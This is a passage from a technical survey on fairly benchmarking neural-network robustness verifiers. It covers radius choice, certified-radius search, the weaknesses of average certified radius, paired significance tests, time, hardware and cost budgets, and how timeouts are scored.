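At a very small radius, nearly every verifier certifies nearly every robust input, and at a very large one, none certifies any. Both cases can hide large differences in tightness. The 12 verifiers that tied at 27% in *SoK* ranged from IBP to MILP. At the same radius on a network with the same architecture but trained on PGD-attacked images, IBP certified 0%, CROWN 15% and MILP 19%. On the largest PGD-trained network, with about 200,000 neurons, all 17 verifiers scored 0%, although 41% of the images survived PGD. The benchmark allowed 60 seconds per image, so a verifier could score 0% because it was too loose or too slow.

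Ceiling effects also appear in current work. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness to changes in a few pixels, and the radius is the number of pixels that may change. Its verifier proves 99.8% of candidate instances at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. A tighter verifier could therefore add at most 0.2 percentage points at three pixels. The overall rate of 87.8% depends on how many instances come from each radius, so adding easy instances would raise it.

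The data set limits which radii make sense. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that radius on images from different classes. Maleki and Adibi give typical radii of about 0.1 for the MNIST digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, where training images from different classes lie closer together.

Within the sensible range, it is better to report several radii than to search for a single ideal one. Maleki and Adibi test four on two digit classifiers, one trained with an SDP-based method and the other with an LP-based one:

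| ε | SDP-trained: LP | SDP-trained: SDP | SDP-trained: PGD limit | LP-trained: LP | LP-trained: SDP | LP-trained: PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 90% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 66% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 42% | 78% | 22% | 78% |

On the SDP-trained network, the SDP verifier leads by 70 percentage points at radius 0.15 but by only 8 at 0.25. On the LP-trained network, the curves cross, and the LP verifier leads by 56 points at 0.25. This crossing needs confirmation because the SDP verifier's results are identical for the two networks at every radius, including running times to a hundredth of a minute. That is hard to explain if the runs were separate.

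The totals also don't show which inputs each verifier certifies. Maleki and Adibi propose first running the LP verifier, which takes little compute, and then running the SDP verifier only on the remaining inputs. On the SDP-trained network at 0.25, this combination certifies 36%, the sum of 14% and 22%, so the two verifiers certified no images in common. Maleki and Adibi explain that the SDP solver often fails to converge on some inputs. The SDP verifier's certified accuracy therefore depends on the solver's reliability as well as the tightness of the relaxation.

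Another approach chooses a different ε for each image. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) does this for 690 instances, with radii between 0 and 16/255. A baseline branch-and-bound verifier tries a radius, and the procedure lowers it if the property is false and raises it if the property is true. This keeps trivial instances out of the benchmark, but the share of instances solved no longer estimates certified accuracy at any one radius.

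Certified accuracy at a single ε can also exaggerate the difference between two methods. If we set ε = 0.3c for each of the three example inputs, CROWN certifies all of them and IBP certifies none, because 0.3c lies between their certified radii. At ε = 0.4c, neither method certifies any.

### Searching for the certified radius

Finding an input's certified radius takes repeated runs of the verifier. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, most of the leading tools for sigmoid networks use binary search. The search starts with a range of possible radii and tests the midpoint. If the verifier succeeds, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.

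For the input with c = 1 and a search range from 0 to 1, CROWN fails at 0.5, succeeds at 0.25, fails at 0.375, succeeds at 0.3125 and fails at 0.34375. Its certified radius, 1/3, lies between the last two values. The search should report 0.3125, the largest radius CROWN verified.

Five tests are too few for an accurate comparison. IBP's search would end at 0.21875, although its certified radius is 0.25. CROWN's reported radius would then be 43% larger than IBP's, when the real difference is 33%. Each further test halves the uncertainty, so ten tests on this range reduce it to about 0.001. The number of tests needed is the base-2 logarithm of the range divided by the tolerance, rounded up.

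The tolerance matters when differences are small, as it did for Salman and colleagues' LP radii. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared VeriNet and DeepCert, the mean radii differed by only 0.0001, the last printed digit, on 14 of the 20 networks. Search errors partly cancel in a mean over 100 images, but we would need to know the tolerance to tell how much of such a difference is real.

A search with ten tests takes about ten times as long as measuring certified accuracy at one radius if every test takes the same time, which is roughly true for IBP or CROWN. Running time is harder to predict with branch and bound, because most of the tests are near the threshold, where instances tend to need the most splits. But the radii found by the search give the whole certification curve. A binary search over the 100 radii that Jovanović and colleagues used would need at most seven tests per image instead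 of 100.

Some programs can compute both measures. The decision-tree verifier in *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes* (2023) limits the number of search steps. Setting the limit to one turns off the search, and the verifier then returns only the verified error at the starting ε. With the search on, the starting ε had almost no effect on the results.

### When a larger radius is easier to prove

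Binary search assumes that if a verifier fails at one radius, it also fails at every larger one. This is true of an exact verifier, because a larger box contains the smaller one and its minimum margin can't be higher. It is also true of IBP, since widening the input intervals never narrows the output interval. CROWN can fail at one radius and succeed at a larger one when the slope of a lower line switches between 1 and 0.

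Adding one neuron to the two-neuron network shows this. Let h3 = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) and let the margin be 0.1 + h3, which is never below 0.1. CROWN's interval for z, the input of h3, is [1 − 3ε, 1 + 2ε]. Up to ε = 2, the upper end is at least as far from zero as the lower end, so CROWN's default rule uses the lower bound h3 ≥ z, and the bound on the margin is 1.1 − 3ε. Beyond ε = 2, the rule switches to h3 ≥ 0 and the bound on the margin jumps to 0.1. CROWN therefore proves the input robust below a radius of about 0.37, fails from there to 2, and succeeds at every larger radius.

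If a verifier fails at one radius but succeeds at a larger one, the result of a binary search can depend on its starting range. In this example, a search from 0 to 1 ends near 0.37, while a search from 0 to 6 tests 3 first, succeeds and ends near 6. Both answers are sound, because a proof for a large box covers every smaller box inside it. To remove the dip from the certification curve, we can count an input as certified at ε if the verifier has proved it robust at ε or any larger radius.

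Jovanović and colleagues describe the same kind of jump when a weight changes instead of the radius. In their small example, CROWN's lower bound is 1 when the weight is zero and falls to almost 0 when the weight is slightly positive. They expect large networks to have many such jumps, since any unstable neuron can cause one. Optimization can also make the curve uneven. α-CROWN tunes its slopes separately at each radius, so it may fail at one radius and succeed at a larger one where the optimization happened to go better.

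### Mean and median radius

Studies usually summarize certified radii by their mean, which gives inputs with large radii more weight. In the example, the input with c = 2 accounts for 57% of the mean (2 out of a total of 3.5), whichever verifier we use. Increasing its radius by 10% raises the mean by 5.7%, while a 10% increase for the input with c = 0.5 raises it by only 1.4%.

The median depends on the middle input, here the one with c = 1, and not on how large the largest radius is. But it also doesn't reflect any improvement that leaves the middle value unchanged. If more than half the inputs have radius zero, the median is zero for every verifier. This would happen on the *SoK* network above, which misclassifies 69% of its images, unless we excluded the misclassified images.

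Comparing the verifiers input by input avoids some of these problems. CROWN's radius is 4/3 of IBP's on all three inputs, so this single ratio fully describes the difference. Ratios need a rule for inputs where one radius is zero. A plot of the two certification curves also shows those inputs.

### The case against average certified radius

The most detailed criticism of the mean comes from randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the underlying classifier gives the most common answer with probability p, and p is at least 1/2, the smoothed classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations up to

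R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using it.

One objection to average certified radius is that easy inputs dominate the average. Raising an input's p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its R from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising another input's p from 0 to 0.76. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing.

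In the extreme case, a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. A classifier that always gives the same answer has p = 1 on every input. In practice, one has to estimate p from a finite number of samples, which keeps R finite, but R grows without limit as the number of samples increases. Sun and colleagues compare this constant classifier with one that is right on every input with p = 0.9, using two equally common classes and σ = 1:

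| Samples per input | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the classifier with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and beyond 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead even though it gets half the inputs wrong.

The effect also appears in trained models. Sun and colleagues deliberately modified a basic training method to concentrate on easy inputs, for example by discarding hard images partway through training. This gave the highest ACR of the methods they compared on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5 it raised ACR from 0.562 to 0.760, but certified accuracy improved only at the larger radii:

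| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| Modified training | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Which model is better depends on the radius. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences and found seven that claimed a new best result based on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii when the number of samples is fixed, and the distribution of p when it varies.

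Part of this criticism applies to deterministic verifiers such as CROWN, whose certification curves can also cross. The mean radius does not show the crossing, and neither does the area under the curve, which is the same quantity. A constant network is robust at every radius, so the example of the useless classifier matters whenever someone uses the mean to compare networks. It matters much less for comparing verifiers on one fixed network, because verifiers cannot change the network's predictions.

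With deterministic verifiers, the mean radius isn't extremely sensitive to easy inputs, because that sensitivity comes from the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near p = 1. In the two-neuron network, CROWN's radius is c/3, so raising c by 0.1 adds the same amount to the mean whether c was 0.5 or 2. Inputs with large radii still contribute more to the mean, but only in proportion to their radii. The reversals in the table above come from estimating p by sampling, which deterministic verifiers don't do.

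### Sampling error

Verification is slow, so many studies use only 100 or 200 test images. One verifier might certify 64 of 100 images and another 60 of the same 100. Judging whether that difference would hold for other images requires statistical inference.

If one verifier certifies 64% of 100 images and another certifies 60%, the standard error of the first share is about 4.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 73%. The interval for the second overlaps most of this range. Comparing the two intervals treats the samples as independent, although both verifiers were tested on the same images. A paired test accounts for this by using only the images on which their results differ. If the verifiers are equally good, each of these images is equally likely to favour either one.

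Suppose two verifiers differ on four images, and the same verifier proves all four. If each were equally likely to prove any image on which they differ, the probability of a result this one-sided would be p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the evidence is weak. If they differ on 24 images and split them 14 to 10, the certified accuracies could still be 64% and 60%, but p rises to 0.54. Papers should report how many images each verifier proved that the other did not.

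When a paper gives only totals, the smallest possible p-value for a difference of d images is 2 × (1/2)^d. This occurs when the verifier with the lower total certifies no image that the other misses. A lead of five images gives a p-value of at least 0.0625, so a lead must be at least six images to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Many published differences are smaller. For example, on one convolutional network in *SoK*, IBP certified 34 images and CROWN 33.

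In Maleki and Adibi's comparison of the LP and SDP verifiers, every certified accuracy is an even percentage, which suggests they tested 50 images. If so, the SDP verifier's 88% to 82% lead on the LP-trained network is only three images, with p at least 0.25. The 70-point lead on the other network would be 35 images, which is far too many to be due to chance.

The test is less useful when one verifier provably dominates the other. Every image on which they differ must then favour the dominant verifier, so the test's assumption that such images are equally likely to favour either one is false. It is more useful to estimate how many more images the dominant verifier certifies. If it certifies four more out of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for its advantage is about 1 to 10 percentage points.

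Comparing certified radii can reveal a difference between verifiers with fewer images, because two radii usually differ even when the verdicts at a chosen ε agree. At ε = 0.4, CROWN and IBP give the same verdict on each of the three example inputs, but CROWN has the larger radius on all three. Six inputs with a larger CROWN radius would give p = 0.03 in the same paired test, though finding each radius takes several runs. The test would establish only which verifier tends to have the larger radius, and the size of the advantage would need its own confidence interval.

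## Comparing at equal time, equal hardware or equal cost

Almost any verifier can tighten its bounds by running longer. α-CROWN can take more gradient steps, and branch and bound can keep splitting. A certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much computation it took. If one verifier proves 64 of 100 images robust at one second per image and another proves 66 at ten minutes per image, the two extra images may reflect the extra time rather than a better method. A fair comparison holds time, hardware or cost equal, but which verifier comes out ahead can depend on which of these is fixed.

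### The kinds of budget

| Budget | What it holds equal | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | Programs that use many cores or a GPU, and well-written code |
| Processor time | Total work over all cores | Programs that run well on a single core |
| Optimiser steps | Number of updates to the slopes or dual variables | Methods with expensive steps |
| Subproblems | Number of parts that branch and bound has to bound | Methods with tight but slow bounds |
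| Memory | How much the program can store at once | Methods that recompute values instead of storing them |
| Money | The price of the machine time | Methods that run well on cheap hardware |

Wall-clock time is what a user notices, but it depends on how many processors the program uses. LeCates and Wu gave each CPU job 40 cores, so Luna's average of 1.41 seconds on acasxu could represent up to 56 seconds of processor time. Wall-clock time also includes work other than computing bounds. In *Veriphi* (2026), α-CROWN took an average of 1.21 seconds per digit image, and running an attack first reduced the total to 0.22 seconds. The attack found counterexamples for 40% of the images, but it did not tighten the bounds on the others.

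Comparing solvers at the same number of optimiser steps isolates the algorithm by removing the effects of hardware and programming skill, but it ignores differences in how long each step takes. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) gave their Big-M solver 180 steps so that it would take about as long as 100 steps of an earlier solver, BDD+. With 100 steps each, Big-M would have run for little more than half as long as BDD+.

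Memory can determine whether a verifier produces any result. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) tried two competing verifiers on a large digit classifier and found no settings that kept either within memory. Cost is the most general budget because it allows comparison across different machines. For this reason, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) let each team choose among cloud machines of equal cost.

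### The price of a subproblem

The number of subproblems is a popular measure of cost because it doesn't depend on the machine. The two-neuron network shows how it can mislead. Suppose we cut the input box into k equal slices along x2 and bound each slice separately. If x2 lies between a and b, IBP allows h1 to reach ε + b and h2 to reach ε − a, so their sum can reach 2ε plus the width of the slice. The same calculation with CROWN's upper lines gives a slightly better bound on the worst slice:

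IBP: m ≥ 1 − 2ε − 2ε/k

CROWN: m ≥ 1 − 2ε − 2ε/(k + 1)

CROWN is tighter for every k. At ε = 0.4, it proves the input robust with four slices, while IBP needs five. Suppose, for illustration, that each slice takes CROWN 2 milliseconds and IBP 1 millisecond. CROWN's proof then takes 8 milliseconds and IBP's takes 5, so IBP is faster even though it needs more subproblems.

*Out of the Shadows* (2025) compared exact bounds with a fast approximation inside one verifier, on 45 acasxu instances. The exact bounds reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.58 to 276.98 but raised the average time from 1.0 to 823.3 seconds.

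*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives enough detail to calculate the time per subproblem. Its method uses linear constraints found during branch and bound to cut away parts of the input box. Relaxed clipping only shrinks the box, which takes little time. Complete clipping also applies the constraints to individual hidden neurons, which gives tighter bounds but takes longer. The table compares them on three sets of competition instances, using the better of two versions of relaxed clipping. The last column is the time per subproblem with complete clipping divided by that with relaxed clipping.

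| Benchmark set | Subproblems, relaxed | Subproblems, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s | 10.7 |
| acasxu | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s | 1.9 |
| nn4sys | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s | 2.6 |

Complete and relaxed clipping proved the same number of properties on each set. Complete clipping needed fewer subproblems on all three sets but saved time only on lsnc, where the number of subproblems fell 12.4-fold and the time per subproblem rose 10.7-fold. On a much harder task, for a quadrotor controller, complete clipping took 22 hours and relaxed clipping took 58. On a larger version of that task, complete clipping was the only one to finish within three days.

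### Plotting the bound against time

Many methods can stop at any moment and still return a sound bound, including α-CROWN after each gradient step, dual LP solvers, and branch and bound after each split. For these methods, we can plot the best lower bound found so far against time instead of choosing one cutoff in advance. The figures below are invented and describe two methods on one instance.

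| Time | Lower bound, method A | Lower bound, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | −0.30 | none yet |
| 2 s | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 5 s | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| 10 s | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 20 s | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 60 s | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Method A has fast steps and a loose relaxation, so its bound improves quickly and then levels off. Method B has slower steps and a tighter relaxation. The curves cross soon after 10 seconds. With a cutoff of 5 seconds, only A proves the property. At 10 seconds both prove it and A's bound is slightly better, and at 20 seconds B's bound is twice as high as A's.

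The same curves also show how long each method takes to reach a given bound. If the margin were 0.1 lower everywhere, both curves would shift down by 0.1. Method A would never prove the property, and B would take between 10 and 20 seconds to prove it. Whoever chooses the cutoff and the difficulty of the instances can therefore determine which method wins, even unintentionally.

Timing should start before any set-up work, such as computing intermediate bounds, because this work may take most of a method's running time. A solver that returns a valid bound only when it finishes appears on the plot as a single point.

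### Solvers at matched running times

De Palma and colleagues compared dual solvers at several time budgets on a CIFAR-10 network trained in the standard way, at radius 5/255. Big-M and BDD+ solve the triangle relaxation. The newer Active Set and Saddle Point solvers use a tighter relaxation, in which the number of constraints per neuron grows exponentially with the number of inputs to that neuron. Active Set keeps only a few of these constraints and adds more as it runs, so its memory use grows, while Saddle Point can use all of them with fixed memory.

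Big-M and BDD+ were tuned to the same average running time. Big-M's bounds were better on average, and both solvers came close to the bounds that Gurobi finds for the triangle LP, in about a tenth of the time. In the same time as Big-M, 80 steps of Active Set gave markedly better bounds, while Saddle Point rarely improved on Big-M. With more time, the gap between Active Set and Saddle Point shrank, and a hybrid that starts with Active Set and continues with Saddle Point gave tighter average bounds than Active Set alone in the same time. The best solver therefore depended on the time budget.

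The dual solvers ran on a GPU and Gurobi ran on four CPU cores, so hardware could have explained part of their advantage over Gurobi. De Palma and colleagues checked this by also running their own solvers on the CPU. Active Set still gave better bounds in less time than Gurobi, which was solving the triangle LP with one extra constraint per neuron. Saddle Point did about as well as Gurobi.

They then used Active Set inside branch and bound, with different numbers of steps per subproblem. These are averages over 100 properties for each of three networks, with a limit of one hour per property:

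| Steps per subproblem | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 s, 10,449 subproblems | 163 s, 2,402 | 200 s, 2,710 |
| 600 | 360 s, 4,806 subproblems | 181 s, 1,404 | 148 s, 1,062 |
| 1,650 | 463 s, 7,485 subproblems | 286 s, 1,635 | 251 s, 1,119 |

Going from 100 to 600 steps reduced the number of subproblems on every network but made verification of the wide network slower. Going to 1,650 steps made verification slower on all three networks and also increased the number of subproblems, which is surprising for a tighter bound. The likely reason is that the program uses Active Set only where it estimates that the tighter bound will save more time than it takes to compute, and otherwise uses Big-M. More steps make Active Set slower, so the program uses it less often.

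The rule behind that choice helps estimate when a tighter bound saves time. Suppose the faster method's lower bound is −0.8 and each split raises it by 0.1. Branch and bound then needs eight levels of splits to raise the bound to 0, and a full tree of that depth has 2⁹ − 1 = 511 subproblems. A method whose bound starts 0.2 higher needs only six levels, or 127 subproblems. In general, improving the starting bound by Δ shrinks the tree by a factor of about 2^(Δ/i), where i is the improvement from one split. The tighter method saves time if its running time per subproblem is higher by less than this factor, which is about 4 in the example. When i is small, a modest gain in tightness can make the tree much smaller.

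More recently, Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) fixed the accuracy of the bounds and compared the times in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*. They took MILP encodings of neural network verification problems and tightened the bounds on every variable, solving one LP for each lower bound and one for each upper bound. Gurobi solved the LPs one after another with the simplex method, while their own solver handled them in batches on a GPU and was 25.7 times faster on average. Their solver gives up a little tightness for this speed. It only approaches the optimum, so they loosened each bound by a small safety margin to keep it valid, and they ignored improvements below 0.0001.

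### Pareto fronts

When no single budget is right for every user, we can plot each verifier's tightness against the resources it uses. A verifier is on the Pareto front if no other verifier is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Verifiers off the front are poor choices at any budget, at least on the instances tested.

Chiu and colleagues report the running time and certified accuracy of ten methods on a small fully connected digit classifier, with ℓ2 perturbations. Three of these bound how fast the network's output can change (its Lipschitz constant) and reuse that bound for every image. LipNaive multiplies together one number per layer, while the two versions of LipSDP solve a semidefinite program, one with the network split into parts and one without. In their table, Chiu and colleagues spread the time taken to compute the bound over the 200 test images.

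| Method | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNaive | 29% | 0.0001 | yes |
| LipSDP, network split | 29.5% | 0.1 | yes |
| LipSDP, whole network | 30.5% | 0.3 | yes |
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 | no |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 | yes |
| LP-ALL | 9% | 75 | no |
| GCP-CROWN | 41% | 173 | yes |
| BICCOS | 38% | 198 | no |
| β-CROWN | 36% | 302 | no |
| Full SDP relaxation | 53% | about 1,100 | yes |

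The front depends on how many images one wants to verify. For a single image, the two versions of LipSDP would take 19 and 62 seconds, and SDP-CROWN would be faster and more accurate than either. The front also depends on the network. On the other eight networks in the study, SDP-CROWN was faster and more accurate than all three branch-and-bound verifiers. But all nine networks were specially trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDP-CROWN can become much less effective without such training, and proposes a successor for ordinary networks.

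A setting on the front isn't necessarily worth its extra running time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* reports that one round of tightening proved 298 queries, while ten rounds proved 301 and took 37% longer. Both settings are on the front, but few users would want to run the slower one unless they needed the three extra queries.

Each point also shows a method at only one setting. *Veriphi* compared three methods on 512 digit images. CROWN proved 62% of them robust at 0.18 seconds per image, α-CROWN 65% at 0.22 seconds and β-CROWN 65% at 0.24 seconds. The paper concludes that tighter bounds may not justify the extra computation. That is reasonable for a time limit of a quarter of a second, but β-CROWN's main advantage comes from splitting, and it can't have done much splitting in the 0.02 seconds it took beyond α-CROWN. With a limit of several minutes,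 it might have proved more images robust, so a method with an adjustable time limit should appear on the plot as a curve.

### CPUs and GPUs

A GPU-based verifier usually devotes the whole GPU to one query at a time, while a CPU-based verifier can often run one query on each core. In an invented example, a GPU verifier takes 10 seconds per query, and a CPU verifier takes 60 seconds per query on one core of a 32-core machine.

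| | GPU verifier | CPU verifier on 32 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Time per query | 10 s | 60 s |
| Queries per hour | 3,600 / 10 = 360 | 32 × 3,600 / 60 = 1,920 |
| Price of the machine per hour | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Cost of 1,000 queries | $5.56 | $0.83 |

The GPU verifier is six times faster on each query, but the CPU verifier completes 5.3 times as many queries per hour. The CPU verifier would still complete more queries per hour as long as it took less than 320 seconds per query. The GPU verifier is better for answering a single query quickly, and the CPU verifier is better for certifying a large test set. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, therefore analyse the two kinds of verifier separately as well as together.

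The CPU figure is accurate only if 32 queries can run side by side at full speed, but they share memory and may slow each other down. Spreading one job over many cores can be even less efficient. On a set of combinatorial auction problems, which don't involve neural networks, Blin and colleagues found that going from 8 to 64 threads on a 56-core machine made a round of linear programs only 2.3 times faster. They interpret their 25.7-fold GPU speed-up on verification problems as the work of about 26 cores under perfect scaling, so a real CPU would need more than that to match the GPU.

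GPUs gain most of their speed from processing many subproblems together in a batch. Blin and colleagues timed the matrix products in their solver on one test problem and found that a batch of 512 took no longer than a batch of 32, so the time per subproblem was a sixteenth as long. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). A tight method that leaves only a few subproblems may leave most of the GPU idle, which is another reason subproblem counts are a poor guide to time. Larger batches also need more memory, so the size of a GPU's memory affects its speed.

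Some tight methods don't suit GPUs. *Fit-LRP* (2026) uses linear programming on CPUs to compute exact final bounds for safety properties of physical systems. It can still beat leading GPU-based branch and bound on the hardest instances.

Numerical precision also matters when comparing verifiers on equal hardware. Many GPUs are much faster with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, and 32-bit numbers take up half the memory. But they have only about seven significant digits. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, and rounding errors can accumulate over the millions of operations a verifier performs. If one program uses 32 bits and another uses 64, small differences between their bounds may come from rounding. It is best to run both at the same precision, or at least to state the precision of each.

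### Start-up overhead

A Python program has to load the language and its libraries before it computes anything. LeCates and Wu measured this startup time on networks so small that the analysis itself takes almost no time. Luna, written in C++, took 0.53 seconds, and auto_LiRPA, written in Python, took about 4.8. On easy instances, this difference can account for most of the running time. The table shows average CPU times on four benchmark sets with this difference subtracted.

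| Benchmark set | Luna | auto_LiRPA | Luna without start-up | auto_LiRPA without start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 1.4 s | 6.2 s | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |
| malbeware | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 3.7 s | 0.5 s |
| cora | 8.4 s | 9.5 s | 7.8 s | 4.7 s |
| cifar100 | 44.9 s | 136.6 s | 44.4 s | 131.8 s |

Luna is faster on all 11 sets if we include start-up time, but auto_LiRPA is faster on five of them if we subtract it. The subtraction is rough, because start-up time can vary with the machine and the network. On safenlp and sat_relu, Luna's average total run time was slightly shorter than its measured start-up time. Still, the reversals on malbeware and cora are too large for a small error to explain.

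Whether to count start-up time depends on how people will use the program. A user who launches it for every query waits for it to start each time. When a verifier loads the library once and calls it thousands of times during branch and bound, start-up adds almost nothing to the time per call.

A GPU also adds fixed overhead. Luna's average time on the small acasxu networks rose from 1.4 seconds on the CPU to 3.9 on the GPU. On cifar100 it fell from 44.9 to 13.3 seconds, even though the GPU average included large networks that the CPU average left out.

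### Ratios for individual instances

Averages over a test set can hide most of the difference between two methods. Ferrari and colleagues call certified accuracy and mean running time "very coarse performance metrics". To study the parts of their verifier, MN-BaB, they also compared running times and subproblem counts on each property. They used two image classifiers with the same architecture. ResNet6-A was trained with light regularization and ResNet6-B with heavier regularization, which makes a network easier to verify.

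Subproblem counts are difficult to compare when a run ends without a proof, because that run has no final count. Ferrari and colleagues therefore counted how many subproblems each version needed to reach the same lower bound. The target was zero if both versions proved the property, and otherwise the lower of their two final bounds. For example, suppose one version stops at −0.10 after 10,000 subproblems, while the other passes −0.10 after 50 and stops at −0.02. The ratio of their counts is 200, although both would count as failures in certified accuracy because neither proved the property.

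By this measure, adding multi-neuron constraints reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of between 100 and 1,000 on both networks. The mean running time fell much less, from 247 to 213 seconds on ResNet6-A, partly because the constraints add computation. Without branching, they raised the average time on that network from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds per image.

Another reason is that some properties are too hard for either version. In an invented example, two methods run on ten instances with a limit of 300 seconds. Both time out on four instances and solve three in one second each. On the remaining three, the old method takes 100 seconds each and the new one takes 10. The mean falls from 150.3 to 123.3 seconds, a drop of only 18%, although the new method is ten times faster on every instance where the times differ. Ferrari and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced BaBSR, an older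 rule for choosing which neuron to split, with their own rule, ACS. ACS reduced the number of subproblems by a further factor of 10 to 100, but the mean time fell by only 12% on ResNet6-A and 21% on ResNet6-B.

Individual running times also show which properties benefit. The constraints and the new rule made little difference on easy properties. On hard ones, the version without either took up to 33 times as long, although its mean time on ResNet6-A was only 1.3 times as long. The ratios also show that ACS needed clearly fewer subproblems on every ResNet6-B property but on only about 75% of ResNet6-A properties.

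These ratios describe only the harder properties, because Ferrari and colleagues left out those that both versions proved before any branching. A subproblem ratio also doesn't reflect how long each subproblem takes, so it should be reported with a time ratio. MN-BaB accounts for the computation each split requires by dividing the expected improvement in the bound by the estimated number of arithmetic operations, then choosing the split with the highest result. This made verification faster on every property, by around 50% on average, but it lowered the mean time on ResNet6-A by only 8%.

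## Timeouts, unfinished runs and scoring rules

Some runs will reach the time limit without finishing, whatever the limit is. If a run is stopped at 300 seconds, we know only that the instance needs more than 300 seconds, and we have no verdict for it. To compute an average running time, we have to either drop the unfinished instances or assign them a time, and either choice can change which verifier ranks higher.

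### Dropping unfinished instances

LeCates and Wu compared Luna and auto_LiRPA on a CPU, averaging widths only over the instances that both programs finished within 300 seconds. On metaroom, a set of 100 image-classification problems in which the camera moves slightly, auto_LiRPA ran out of time on five instances, so the average width of 0.16 for each program covers only 95. On a GPU both programs finished all 100, and Luna's average was 12.78.

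If Luna's bounds are the same on both machines, its 100 widths add up to 1,278, and the 95 instances in the CPU average contribute only about 15 of that. The five missing instances then average (1,278 − 15)/5, or about 250, so the CPU average leaves out 99% of the total width. Assuming equal bounds is reasonable because, on the seven sets where both programs finished every instance on both machines, Luna's two averages never differ by more than 0.01.

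The missing instances also affect the comparison between Luna and auto_LiRPA. The two programs tie on metaroom on the CPU, but on the GPU auto_LiRPA's average is 13.17, so Luna's intervals are 3% narrower.

Averaging each program's results over only the instances it finished would have been worse. Luna finished all 100 instances on the CPU as well, five more than auto_LiRPA. Those five instances would have made Luna look about 80 times looser, with an average of about 12.78 against auto_LiRPA's 0.16.

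The same calculation for the other two sets with CPU timeouts shows that dropping instances can bias an average either way:

| Benchmark set | Luna's width where both finished (CPU) | Luna's width on all instances (GPU) | Implied width of the missing instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| metaroom | 0.16 (95 instances) | 12.78 (100) | about 250 |
| tllverifybench | 207.98 (20) | 293.12 (32) | 435 |
| cifar100 | 4.63 (100) | 4.23 (200) | 3.83 |

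On cifar100, auto_LiRPA timed out on every instance of the larger of two networks, which has the narrower intervals. On metaroom and tllverifybench, the missing instances are the ones with loose bounds. One possible reason is that unstable neurons both loosen the bounds and add computation, so slow instances may often have loose bounds.

Many of these gaps are avoidable, because an unfinished run may already have computed a sound bound. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, IBP can't verify the property if it has time to cut the box into just two slices, but its lower bound has already risen from −0.6 to −0.2. Recording only "timeout" discards this bound. If a program returned its best bound at the deadline, it would leave a gap only where even the initial pass didn't finish in time.

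### Penalised running times

A running time can't be rescued in the same way. *Run2Survive* (2020), which studies how to pick the best solver for each problem, compares three treatments of a timed-out run: ignoring it, counting the time limit, and counting ten times the limit. The last two are cases of the penalised average runtime, PAR-k. With a time limit T,

PAR-k = (total time on solved instances + k·T·number of timeouts) / (number of instances).

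How timeouts are scored makes a large difference to auto_LiRPA's average CPU time on tllverifybench. The average is 45 seconds over the 20 instances it finished. Including the 12 timeouts raises this to 141 seconds under PAR-1, 253 under PAR-2 and 1,153 under PAR-10.

It can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two methods run on ten instances with a 300-second limit. Method A solves eight in 5 seconds each, and method B solves nine in 100 seconds each.

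| Rule | Method A | Method B | Winner | Value of an answer just before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop timeouts | 5 s | 100 s | A | – |
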